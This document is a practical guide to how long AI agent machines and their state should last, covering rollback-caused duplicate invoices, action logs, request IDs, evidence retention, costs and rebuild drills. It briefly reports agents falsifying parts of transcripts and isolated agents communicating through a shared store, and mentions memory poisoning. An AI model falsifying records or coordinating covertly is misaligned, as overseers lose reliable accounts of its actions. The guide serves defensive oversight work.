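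Machines that can all write to one outside store are not truly separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the July 2026 incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through a shared package store.

### How a rollback sends an invoice twice

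A rollback can itself cause a mistake outside the machine. Suppose the accounts assistant also bills the firm's customers and keeps a list of sent invoices on its disk.

| Time | What happens | Invoice 2041 on the assistant's list | Copies the customer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| **09:00** | The operator takes a snapshot | Unsent | 0 |
| **09:10** | The assistant emails the invoice and updates the list | Sent | 1 |
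| **09:15** | A software upgrade breaks the spreadsheet program | Sent | 1 |
| **09:20** | The operator rolls the machine back to 09:00 | Unsent | 1 |
| **09:25** | The assistant resumes and sends every unsent invoice | Sent | 2 |

The rollback repaired the spreadsheet program and restored the list as it was at 09:00, but by 09:20 that list no longer matched the customer's mailbox. The customer may notice the duplicate if the second email has the same invoice number. But if the assistant gives the invoice a new number, the two emails look like separate bills, and the customer may pay both.

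A rollback can also make the agent lose track of something it created. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new login for a cloud service, then returns to a point before the request. It asks for another login and manages that one from then on. The first login remains active, but the agent has no record of it.

This can happen without anyone choosing a rollback, because many harnesses automatically return to their last saved point after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of related problems from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. The problems include emails sent again, repeated charges to customers, and tools that run a second time when a paused task resumes.

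Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant sends the invoice and then records it, a crash between the two steps leads to a second invoice. If it records the invoice first, a crash leaves the invoice marked as sent although the customer never received it. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Sending first failed in 90 cases and recording first failed in 93.

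These figures show how much harm an interruption can do at the worst time, not how often interruptions happen. In the 1,735 ordinary task runs, only 2.3% left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. But most of those tasks involved local files, databases or simulated rooms, so they had few outside effects. An assistant that sends invoices all day would be at greater risk of leaving unrecorded effects.

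### Preventing the second invoice

One remedy is to keep an action log outside the machine, where a rollback can't rewind it. Before the assistant sends anything, the harness writes an entry such as "about to email invoice 2041". Afterwards it adds the time and the mail service's confirmation. When the assistant resumes at 09:25, the harness compares the log with the restored list and marks the invoice as sent. If the log has the first entry but no confirmation, the harness should check whether the email went out before trying again. A session log can serve as the action log if the harness keeps it intact during a rollback and checks it before continuing.

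Another remedy is to give each outside action a unique request ID. The receiving service stores the ID with its first response. If the same ID arrives again, the service returns that response without repeating the action. For this to work after a rollback, the harness has to choose the ID before the first attempt and store it outside the machine, or derive it from something that won't change, such as "send-invoice-2041". The service must also keep the ID for at least as long as the period a rollback might cover.

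The model shouldn't make up the reference number that a bank uses to detect repeated transfers. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. In all ten trials in which they restored the agent to a point before the transfer, it made the transfer again with a new reference, and the bank accepted both transfers. In ten trials without a restore, it made no duplicate transfers. The sample is small and used one model, Qwen3-32B, but the cause applies to other language models too. Ordinary programs usually repeat a request exactly, whereas a language model generates the text again, and even its most predictable setting doesn't guarantee the same result.

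Some services don't accept request numbers, and ordinary email has no dependable way to reject a duplicate, so the assistant should also check the outside services before it resumes. It can look in the mailbox's sent folder and compare the bookkeeping service's records with its own list. This check can also catch changes that no log of the assistant's actions would contain, such as a payment a customer has made in the meantime. Wu and colleagues describe a saved list of recipients for confidential documents that includes somebody who has since left the company. A rollback puts that person back on the list.

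Vague wording makes such checks harder. Wu and colleagues examined saved states and found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the assistant writes in its notes that a discount "applies now", a rollback to an older copy can make the discount look current after it has expired. Writing "applies until 30 June" instead avoids this.

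A rollback can make a used approval look unused. If the owner approves a payment and the assistant makes it, rolling back to a point between the two lets the assistant use the approval again. In two trials by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted the same one twice, while a service that kept its own record of used approvals rejected the second use. Ding and colleagues warn that a rollback can also restore a revoked permission.

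Zheng and colleagues propose a system, also called ACRFence, that would combine several of these checks. It would log every irreversible action, and after a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the amount and recipient matched an earlier payment, the system would return the recorded result without paying again. If the recipient differed, it would block the request until someone confirmed it was a new course of action. They haven't built the system yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes. An owner who has a choice should prefer a service that rejects repeated numbers by a fixed rule.

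Once the customer has two invoices, the assistant can only correct the mistake with another action, such as a cancellation or a credit note. That action also needs a log entry and a request number, or the assistant may send a second credit note after the next rollback.

### How repairs destroy evidence

The quickest repair often removes the evidence of what went wrong. A wipe destroys any log stored only on the machine, and a rollback removes most of what happened after the snapshot. In the invoice example, rolling back at 09:20 also deletes the broken installation, so nobody can find out why the upgrade failed unless a record exists elsewhere.

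An investigator can still examine a kept machine, but its contents may have changed since the mistake, which may have happened weeks earlier. The agent may have overwritten files as it continued working, or deleted the only copy of a faulty download while tidying a folder. A malicious program may have edited the logs.

An operator can keep a record of the damaged machine and still repair it by saving a copy first. The operator cuts the machine's network connection, so that it can't do more harm or receive further instructions, then takes a snapshot and stores it where the agent can't reach it before wiping the machine or rolling it back. If the snapshot saves only the disk, as a Fly.io checkpoint does, the operator has to list the running programs and copy any useful output first. Because the snapshot may contain working logins, the operator should restrict access to it and revoke those logins.

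Anthropic's test incidents show the value of keeping records after the work ends. The company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and found all three cases by the next day. It searched 141,006 saved test runs, of which only six were involved. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, so without the saved runs the incidents might have stayed unknown. The earliest incident dated from April, at least twelve weeks before the review, so a 30-day limit on records would have erased the evidence of it.

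Records can also be false. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Moving a record off the machine prevents the agent from editing it later, but doesn't help if the entry was already wrong. An investigator therefore needs records from more than one place, preferably made by systems the agent doesn't control. If the session log lists one email and the mail provider's records list two, the mismatch suggests that one of them is wrong.

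### Which records to send out, and how long they last

The harness should send each action and its result to outside storage immediately, with the time and any request number or confirmation, because a copy made at the end of the day will miss the events just before a crash. It should save approvals in the same way, including who gave them and what they covered, along with changes to the agent's notes, skills and schedules. It should also record the versions of the model, harness and base image, as well as every snapshot and rollback. Without an entry for the rollback at 09:20, an investigator would see two identical emails and no reason for the second.

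Network records are useful because they don't depend on the agent's own account. According to Anthropic, outbound internet traffic in Claude Code's cloud sessions passes through a proxy that logs the requested host names. The log can show that a machine contacted an unexpected website, but not what it sent there. None of these records should contain passwords or tokens, since people will keep them long after the task.

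How far back an investigator can look depends partly on the product. Wu and colleagues describe what five systems save for recovery.

| | What it saves | When it saves | How long it keeps the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LangGraph** | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each step, if the developer turns saving on | No limit by default |
| **CrewAI** | Task progress, results and agents' memory | After each task by default | No limit unless the developer sets one |
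| **Hermes Agent** | Project files up to 10 MB each | Before changing files, if checkpoints are on | At most 20 copies per project and 500 MB in total |
| **Cline** | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and commands | No limit by default |
| **E2B snapshots** | Disk and memory | When the developer's program requests it | Until somebody deletes them |

These copies are mainly for recovery and are incomplete as records. A series of file snapshots can show that the matching script changed between 10:00 and 10:30, but not which email led the assistant to change it. Hermes Agent's limit of 20 copies covers only about two days if the agent changes one project's files in ten exchanges a day. LangGraph and CrewAI set no limit, but their history may still be short, because the developer chooses where to store the copies and a wipe would delete any kept in a file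 on the machine itself.

A transcript may last longer than the machine. An owner who discovers a problem in July may still have April's transcript from Managed Agents, but an unused snapshot of April's disk will have expired under the default settings at Modal or Vercel.

The owner should set the retention period by how long a mistake could go unnoticed. A customer who paid the same invoice twice in January might discover it only when closing the year's books the following spring, so the owner should keep the accounts assistant's action log for at least 15 months. The assistant's snapshots contain bank statements and logins, so the owner could delete most snapshots once each month's accounts have been checked. If a machine was involved in an unexplained error, the owner should keep its snapshot until somebody has found the cause.

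## Choosing a lifetime for a given job

The accounts assistant's action log has to last 15 months, but its bank session needs only a few minutes. No single lifetime suits both, so the owner should set a separate lifetime for each layer of state before deciding how long the machine has to last.

### Five questions for each layer

1. **What must survive?** Name the later task that will use this layer. If nobody can name one, the layer can end with the current task.
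2. **Who else can write to it?** Suppliers can put text in the assistant's inbox, package maintainers can change its libraries, and colleagues may share its cache. The more outsiders can write to a layer, the sooner somebody should review or replace it.
3. **How hard is it to rebuild?** If a script can recreate the layer in minutes, keep the script instead.
4. **What harm can it carry?** It might hold a working login, a year of bank data or a mistaken rule about payments.
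5. **When does it expire?** Choose a date or an event, and decide which person or program will do the deleting.

The assistant will need its text-recognition program for April's accounts, and installing it takes eight minutes. Only the publisher can change the program, but a release could be malicious. The owner can therefore put a specific version in the base image, rebuild the image from time to time, and discard each machine's copy.

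The owner should keep the assistant's notes outside the machine, because next month's task will use them and no script can recreate what the owner said in March. The owner should also review each change to the notes, because a supplier's invoice can influence what the assistant writes, and a wrong note can do harm for months.

Most layers can be moved off the machine in this way. The machine then has to last only as long as the layers that can't be moved, such as a running program or a database that takes hours to load. If there are none, the harness can destroy the machine after every task.

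OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, which describes a toolkit for developers, similarly separates the harness's record of the conversation and approvals from the saved state of one sandbox and from a snapshot of files for starting a new one. Developers can mark a setting as ephemeral, so that each new machine gets a fresh value. By default, the toolkit keeps the agent's memory files in the sandbox's workspace, so destroying the workspace also destroys those files unless the developer stores their folders elsewhere.

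### What setup costs, and what keeping costs

A month of fresh machines costs

n × s × r

where n is the number of tasks, s is the setup time in hours and r is the machine's hourly price. A month with one kept machine costs

n × w × r + S + U

where w is the time it takes to resume, S is the price of storage, and U is upkeep, meaning the value of the time somebody spends inspecting and updating the machine. Both formulas leave out the task itself, which costs about the same either way. The two totals are equal when

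n = (S + U) / (r × (s − w)).

According to E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, the company charges $0.0504 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0162 for each GiB of memory, and nothing for a paused machine. Its competitor Daytona charges the same for memory, and charged the same for processors in a May comparison by Northflank (2026), which also rents sandboxes. But Daytona charges $0.000108 an hour for each GiB of disk after the first five.

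At either company, a machine with two processors and 4 GiB of memory costs

2 × $0.0504 + 4 × $0.0162 = $0.1656 an hour.

The 13-minute Elixir setup therefore costs about 3.6 cents. Suppose the kept machine has a 20 GiB disk, resumes in one second, and takes half an hour of somebody's time each month at $60 an hour. Suppose also that Daytona charges for the disk around the clock, which comes to 15 × $0.000108 × 730 = $1.18 a month.

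| | E2B | Daytona |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage per month** | Included | $1.18 |
| **Break-even, ignoring upkeep** | Keeping is cheaper from the first task | About 33 tasks a month |
| **Break-even, with $30 of upkeep** | About 840 tasks a month | About 870 tasks a month |

Upkeep and waiting time both matter far more than the choice of provider. If a programmer whose time is also worth $60 an hour waits through each setup, every setup costs another $13, and the kept machine pays for itself at three tasks a month. If nobody is waiting, hundreds of setups cost less than half an hour of an administrator's time.

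Other prices shift the break-even point. Northflank's own rates in May were lower for processors and memory but higher for disk, at $0.15 per GB a month. At those rates, the same machine would break even at about 210 tasks, ignoring upkeep. A smaller disk lowers the break-even point. *Billing*, an older Fly.io page, gives about 5 GB as typical for a development environment, and a disk that size would fit within Daytona's free allowance.

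Creating a machine costs almost nothing by itself, since Vercel charges $0.60 per million. Resuming one is also cheap. *Everyone says computers now* points out that a thousand wakes at a second each add up to about a quarter of an hour, which would cost less than five cents at the price above for machine time. The delay matters only if the machine wakes constantly and does very little each time.

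A kept machine becomes expensive if it doesn't go to sleep. At $0.1656 an hour, leaving it on all month costs about $121. Memory can account for most of the bill. In the Fly.io forum thread *My sprites bill ended up much larger than I expected*, one user reports July charges of $44.53 for memory and $5.13 for processors, and guesses that agents hold a fair amount of memory while most of the computing happens at the model's provider. Fly.io charges for the memory a machine actually uses, so closing idle programs can lower the bill. E2B charges for what the customer has allocated, so the customer has to choose a smaller machine to lower the bill.

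For the accounts assistant, reinstalling the text-recognition program once a month costs two cents, and keeping the disk would cost at most a dollar or so. Both amounts are small enough that the owner can base the decision on something other than cost.

### Where OpenClaw's setup time goes

OpenClaw can run an agent's session on a rented cloud machine. When the session stops, OpenClaw destroys the machine, and the user's next message starts a new one. OpenClaw's *Worker hibernation plan* (2026) breaks the new machine's setup into five steps.

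1. OpenClaw rents a machine and waits for it to start, which takes minutes.
2. It runs the user's setup script, which typically installs Node.js, a program for running JavaScript.
3. It registers the machine with the user's OpenClaw server. To do this, the machine downloads the full OpenClaw package, which the plan identifies as the largest cost on a fresh machine.
4. The server sends over its own software, which can come to about 240 MB.
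5. OpenClaw copies the agent's workspace onto the machine.

Two trials on Amazon's cloud took 221 and 311 seconds. At the price used above, the slower one costs only 1.4 cents, but a user who has just sent a message may have to wait five minutes for the agent to start.

The developers chose to take a snapshot when a session ends and start later machines from it. In a test with local containers, this cut startup time from 101 seconds to 40. They haven't yet shown a saving on Amazon's cloud, because the snapshot step there needed an administrator's token and OpenClaw fell back to full setup.

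Before saving a machine's disk as a snapshot, OpenClaw deletes the machine's identity, its access token and every workspace. The snapshot keeps the operating system, installed software and downloaded packages, so users of the same configuration can share it without inheriting each other's files. OpenClaw deletes snapshots that nobody has used for 14 days. If a user edits the setup script or picks a different machine size, the next session sets up from scratch instead of using the old snapshot.

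The developers also considered stopping each machine and keeping its disk. They decided against it partly because the hosting company Hetzner charges full price for a stopped server. Keeping a machine that was stopped during an OpenClaw upgrade would also be useless, because OpenClaw would replace it when it restarted. They have put off saving each session's workspace until usage data show that people return to old sessions often enough to justify the storage.

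For a team that already uses snapshots like these, keeping a machine saves little setup time. If a fresh machine is ready in 40 seconds and a kept one in one second, keeping it saves less than a fifth of a cent per task. The team would have to run about 17,000 tasks a month to cover $30 of extra monthly upkeep. The remaining reasons to keep the machine are to preserve its unfinished work and running programs.

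### How the wipe interval affects risk

The cost formula leaves out the harm that a machine can carry from one task to the next if it isn't wiped in between. A simple model shows how this risk grows with the time between wipes.

Suppose each task has a chance p of leaving something harmful behind, and the operator wipes the machine every k tasks. The task right after a wipe always starts clean. The next one starts clean with probability 1 − p, the one after that with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of clean starts between two wipes is

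1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(k−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p.

Dividing by k gives the share of tasks that start clean, so the share that start on a tainted machine is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (kp).

If one task in 1,000 leaves something harmful, the results are as follows.

| Tasks between wipes | Share of tasks that start on a tainted machine |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0% |
| **20** | 0.9% |
| **50** | 2.4% |
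| **200** | 9.3% |
| **1,000** | 37% |

As long as k × p is small, the share of tasks that start tainted is close to (k − 1) × p / 2, so halving the interval between wipes roughly halves that share. The share depends on the number of tasks between wipes, not the number of days. A monthly wipe gives the accounts assistant a clean start every time, but a machine that does 20 tasks a day gets through 600 in a month, and about 25% of them would start tainted.

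An operator can weigh this against the cost of setup. With the Elixir project's 13-minute setup, wiping that busy machine after every task would cost about $21.50 a month. Wiping it every 20 tasks, or once a day, would cost about $1.10 a month and leave 0.9% of tasks starting on a tainted machine. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the machine can reach, because a stale file on a test server is a nuisance, but a planted payment instruction could cost more than years of setup.

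All of these figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured p for real agents, and it surely differs between an agent that reads only its owner's files and one that reads strangers' email. The model also makes three assumptions:

- **Tasks are independent.** If harmful tasks come in clusters, for example because one website plants instructions several days in a row, they spoil fewer of the intervals between wipes. The true share is then lower for the same average p.
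- **Nobody detects the harm.** Inspections that find it early reduce the share.
- **A wipe removes the harm.** If the harm is in a layer that survives the wipe, such as the notes or a shared cache, the interval that matters is how often somebody cleans that layer.

The model includes only the problems a task inherits from earlier tasks. Even if the machine were wiped after every task, one task in 1,000 would still go wrong, and that task could send a payment before the wipe.

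### A replaceable machine with a reviewed notes folder

Notes that outlast the machine need a separate check. One design destroys the machine after every task but keeps a folder of notes that a person has approved.

1. The harness starts a new machine and attaches the approved notes in a form the agent can read but not change.
2. The agent does the job and writes any suggested notes to a separate folder.
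3. The harness copies the suggestions out and destroys the machine.
4. The owner compares the suggestions with the existing notes and approves, edits or rejects each one.

OpenAI's toolkit has a read-only memory mode that suits the first step. In that mode the agent produces no new memory after a run, so the developer would have it write the suggestions to an ordinary output file. OpenAI also advises developers to review files before moving them out of a sandbox, especially when the agent can read private documents.

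This design causes delay and takes up people's attention, because somebody must approve a lesson from one task before the agent can use it in the next. That hardly matters for monthly accounts but would be tiresome with an agent that does 20 tasks a day. A team that busy could review only the notes that mention payments, permissions or outside links.

### Three jobs

The table applies the five questions to three jobs: a single bug fix, the monthly accounts, and a three-week research project to improve a forecasting model.

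| | One bug fix | Monthly accounts | Three-week research run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Installed software** | Shared cache, rebuilt weekly or when dependencies change | Fixed versions in the base image | Kept for the run, with every installation added to a recipe |
| **Working files** | Pushed to a branch, then deleted | Script and spreadsheet in a repository. Statement deleted once the owner has checked the accounts | Results copied out daily, the rest kept until the run ends |
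| **Running programs** | End with the task | End with the task | Kept as long as an experiment needs them |
| **Logins** | Push access to one branch, for one task | Minutes for the bank. Email and bookkeeping through a proxy, renewed yearly | Through a proxy, revoked when the run ends |
| **Notes** | In the repository, reviewed with the code | In a reviewed folder | Kept for the run, and only reviewed lessons outlive it |
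| **Action log** | Until the fix has proved itself in use | At least 15 months | Until others have checked the results |
| **The machine** | One task | One task | Three weeks, with an end date |

**The bug fix** is the easiest case because the project already has a repository. A team that sends 20 tasks a day, 22 days a month, would spend about $16 a month repeating the Elixir setup, so a cache is worth having mainly to avoid the wait. The cache is also the layer that most people can affect, so it deserves the most careful inspection.

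**The monthly accounts** build on earlier months' work, but each month's new machine can fetch all of that work as files. The harness saves the spreadsheet, the script and the log, then destroys the machine. Keeping the machine might save the assistant a few minutes, but it would leave bank statements on a disk that nobody uses for four weeks.

**The research run** is a stronger case for a lasting machine. Some experiments run overnight, the agent compares new results with a large working set, and it can't predict which intermediate file it will need next week. A machine like the one priced above would cost about $83 if it ran for the whole three weeks, or $28 if it slept for 16 hours a day. The researcher also has to check the provider's limits. *Everyone says computers now* reports that a machine on E2B's paid Pro plan can run continuously for up to 24 hours, then has to pause before it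 can continue.

Even here, risky steps can run on disposable machines alongside the lasting one, as Northflank's *Persistent vs ephemeral AI sandboxes* recommends. The lasting machine keeps the code, libraries and chosen results. If the agent needs to try a package from an unknown author, for example, the harness starts a temporary machine with a copy of the relevant files, runs the experiment there, brings back only the results table, and destroys the machine.

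Suppose the agent runs 20 experiments a day for three weeks, or 420 in total. If they all ran on one machine, and each had the same one-in-1,000 chance of tainting it, about 18% would start on a machine that was already tainted. With disposable machines, an experiment can affect the next one only through the results it sends back.

Temporary machines need supervision too. Northflank warns that when a deletion fails, the abandoned machine can keep costing money and holding credentials. The harness should retry failed deletions and regularly check running machines against active tasks. The main machine needs a maximum age, a disk space limit and a rule for deleting it. Northflank sells both kinds of sandbox, so it benefits when customers use both, but dividing work between them doesn't depend on its products.

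### What security agencies recommend

Official guidance covers short-lived access in more detail than short-lived machines. The most detailed document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies want organisations to replace fixed, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to withdraw extra permissions as soon as a subtask ends.

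They recommend several measures that make it safer to wipe or restore an agent's machine, though they don't tell organisations to wipe it after each task. They advise organisations to isolate agents so that a failure stays contained, prevent them from writing to the logs, and keep earlier versions to return to. Organisations should also test their procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, as well as any request to delete logs.

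The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. That principle favours wiping the machine whenever the only drawback is a few minutes of setup.

They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The accounts assistant's work hardly qualifies, since it reads a firm's bank statements and posts to its books. A fresh machine every month wouldn't make the task less sensitive, but the owner could follow the advice more closely by downloading the statement personally and having the assistant prepare entries for approval instead of posting them.

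Other bodies address risks that remain after a machine is wiped. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes memory poisoning in its top ten for agents and notes that it has changed agents' behaviour long after the first contact. That supports reviewing an agent's notes separately from its machine. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents can retain access if an organisation is slow to retire them securely. For the research run, this means deciding before the work begins when to revoke the logins, because people may pay less attention later.

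### The rebuild drill

Any plan to replace a machine depends on a recipe that works. The only reliable test is to build a new machine from the recipe and see what is missing. For an accounts assistant that has used one machine for six months, the drill could go like this:

1. Collect the recipe: the base image, the setup script, the repository, the approved notes and the list of services the assistant uses.
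2. Take a snapshot of the old machine and suspend it, so that its scheduled jobs can't run during the test.
3. Build a new machine using only the recipe. Nobody may copy a file from the old disk. Connect the new machine to test accounts instead of the real bank, mailbox and books.
4. Give the assistant the documents for a month whose accounts the owner has already checked, and compare its entries with the correct ones.
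5. Write down every failure and difference. Look for the cause in the snapshot, then correct the recipe and build again from the beginning.
6. Stop when a new machine completes the month without help, and record how long the setup took.

The setup time from the last step can replace the guess in the cost formula. The differences are usually more interesting. On this assistant's machine, the drill might find the following:

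| What happens on the new machine | What the old machine had | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The script stops with an error** | A newer version of a library | Add that version to the setup script |
| **4 March becomes 3 April** | An edited settings file | Put the file in the repository, with a note explaining the edit |
| **A folder of exchange rates is empty** | A nightly download that the agent scheduled | Fetch the rates at the start of each task |
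| **Nothing else changes** | 3 GB of old statements and temporary files | Save any records the firm must keep, and let the rest go |

The assistant should repeat a month whose answers are already known, because a test that only checked whether it finished would have missed the wrong date.

OpenClaw's developers ran into problems of this kind when they tried their snapshots on real machines. The 60-second limit for saving a snapshot was too short, so they raised it to 180 seconds. On standard Ubuntu machines with restrictive default permissions, they also had to change the permissions on newly installed software. Their test plan includes deliberately starting from an outdated snapshot to confirm that OpenClaw falls back to a full setup. An operator who relies on a cache should do the same, because otherwise the full setup may go untested until the cache is lost.

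A machine that lasts only one task goes through most of this drill each time it starts. The owner of a kept machine could run the drill every three months and after any major change. If the new machine passes, the owner can let it do the next month's real accounts while keeping the old one suspended in case something is missing. After checking those accounts, the owner can revoke the old machine's logins and delete it.
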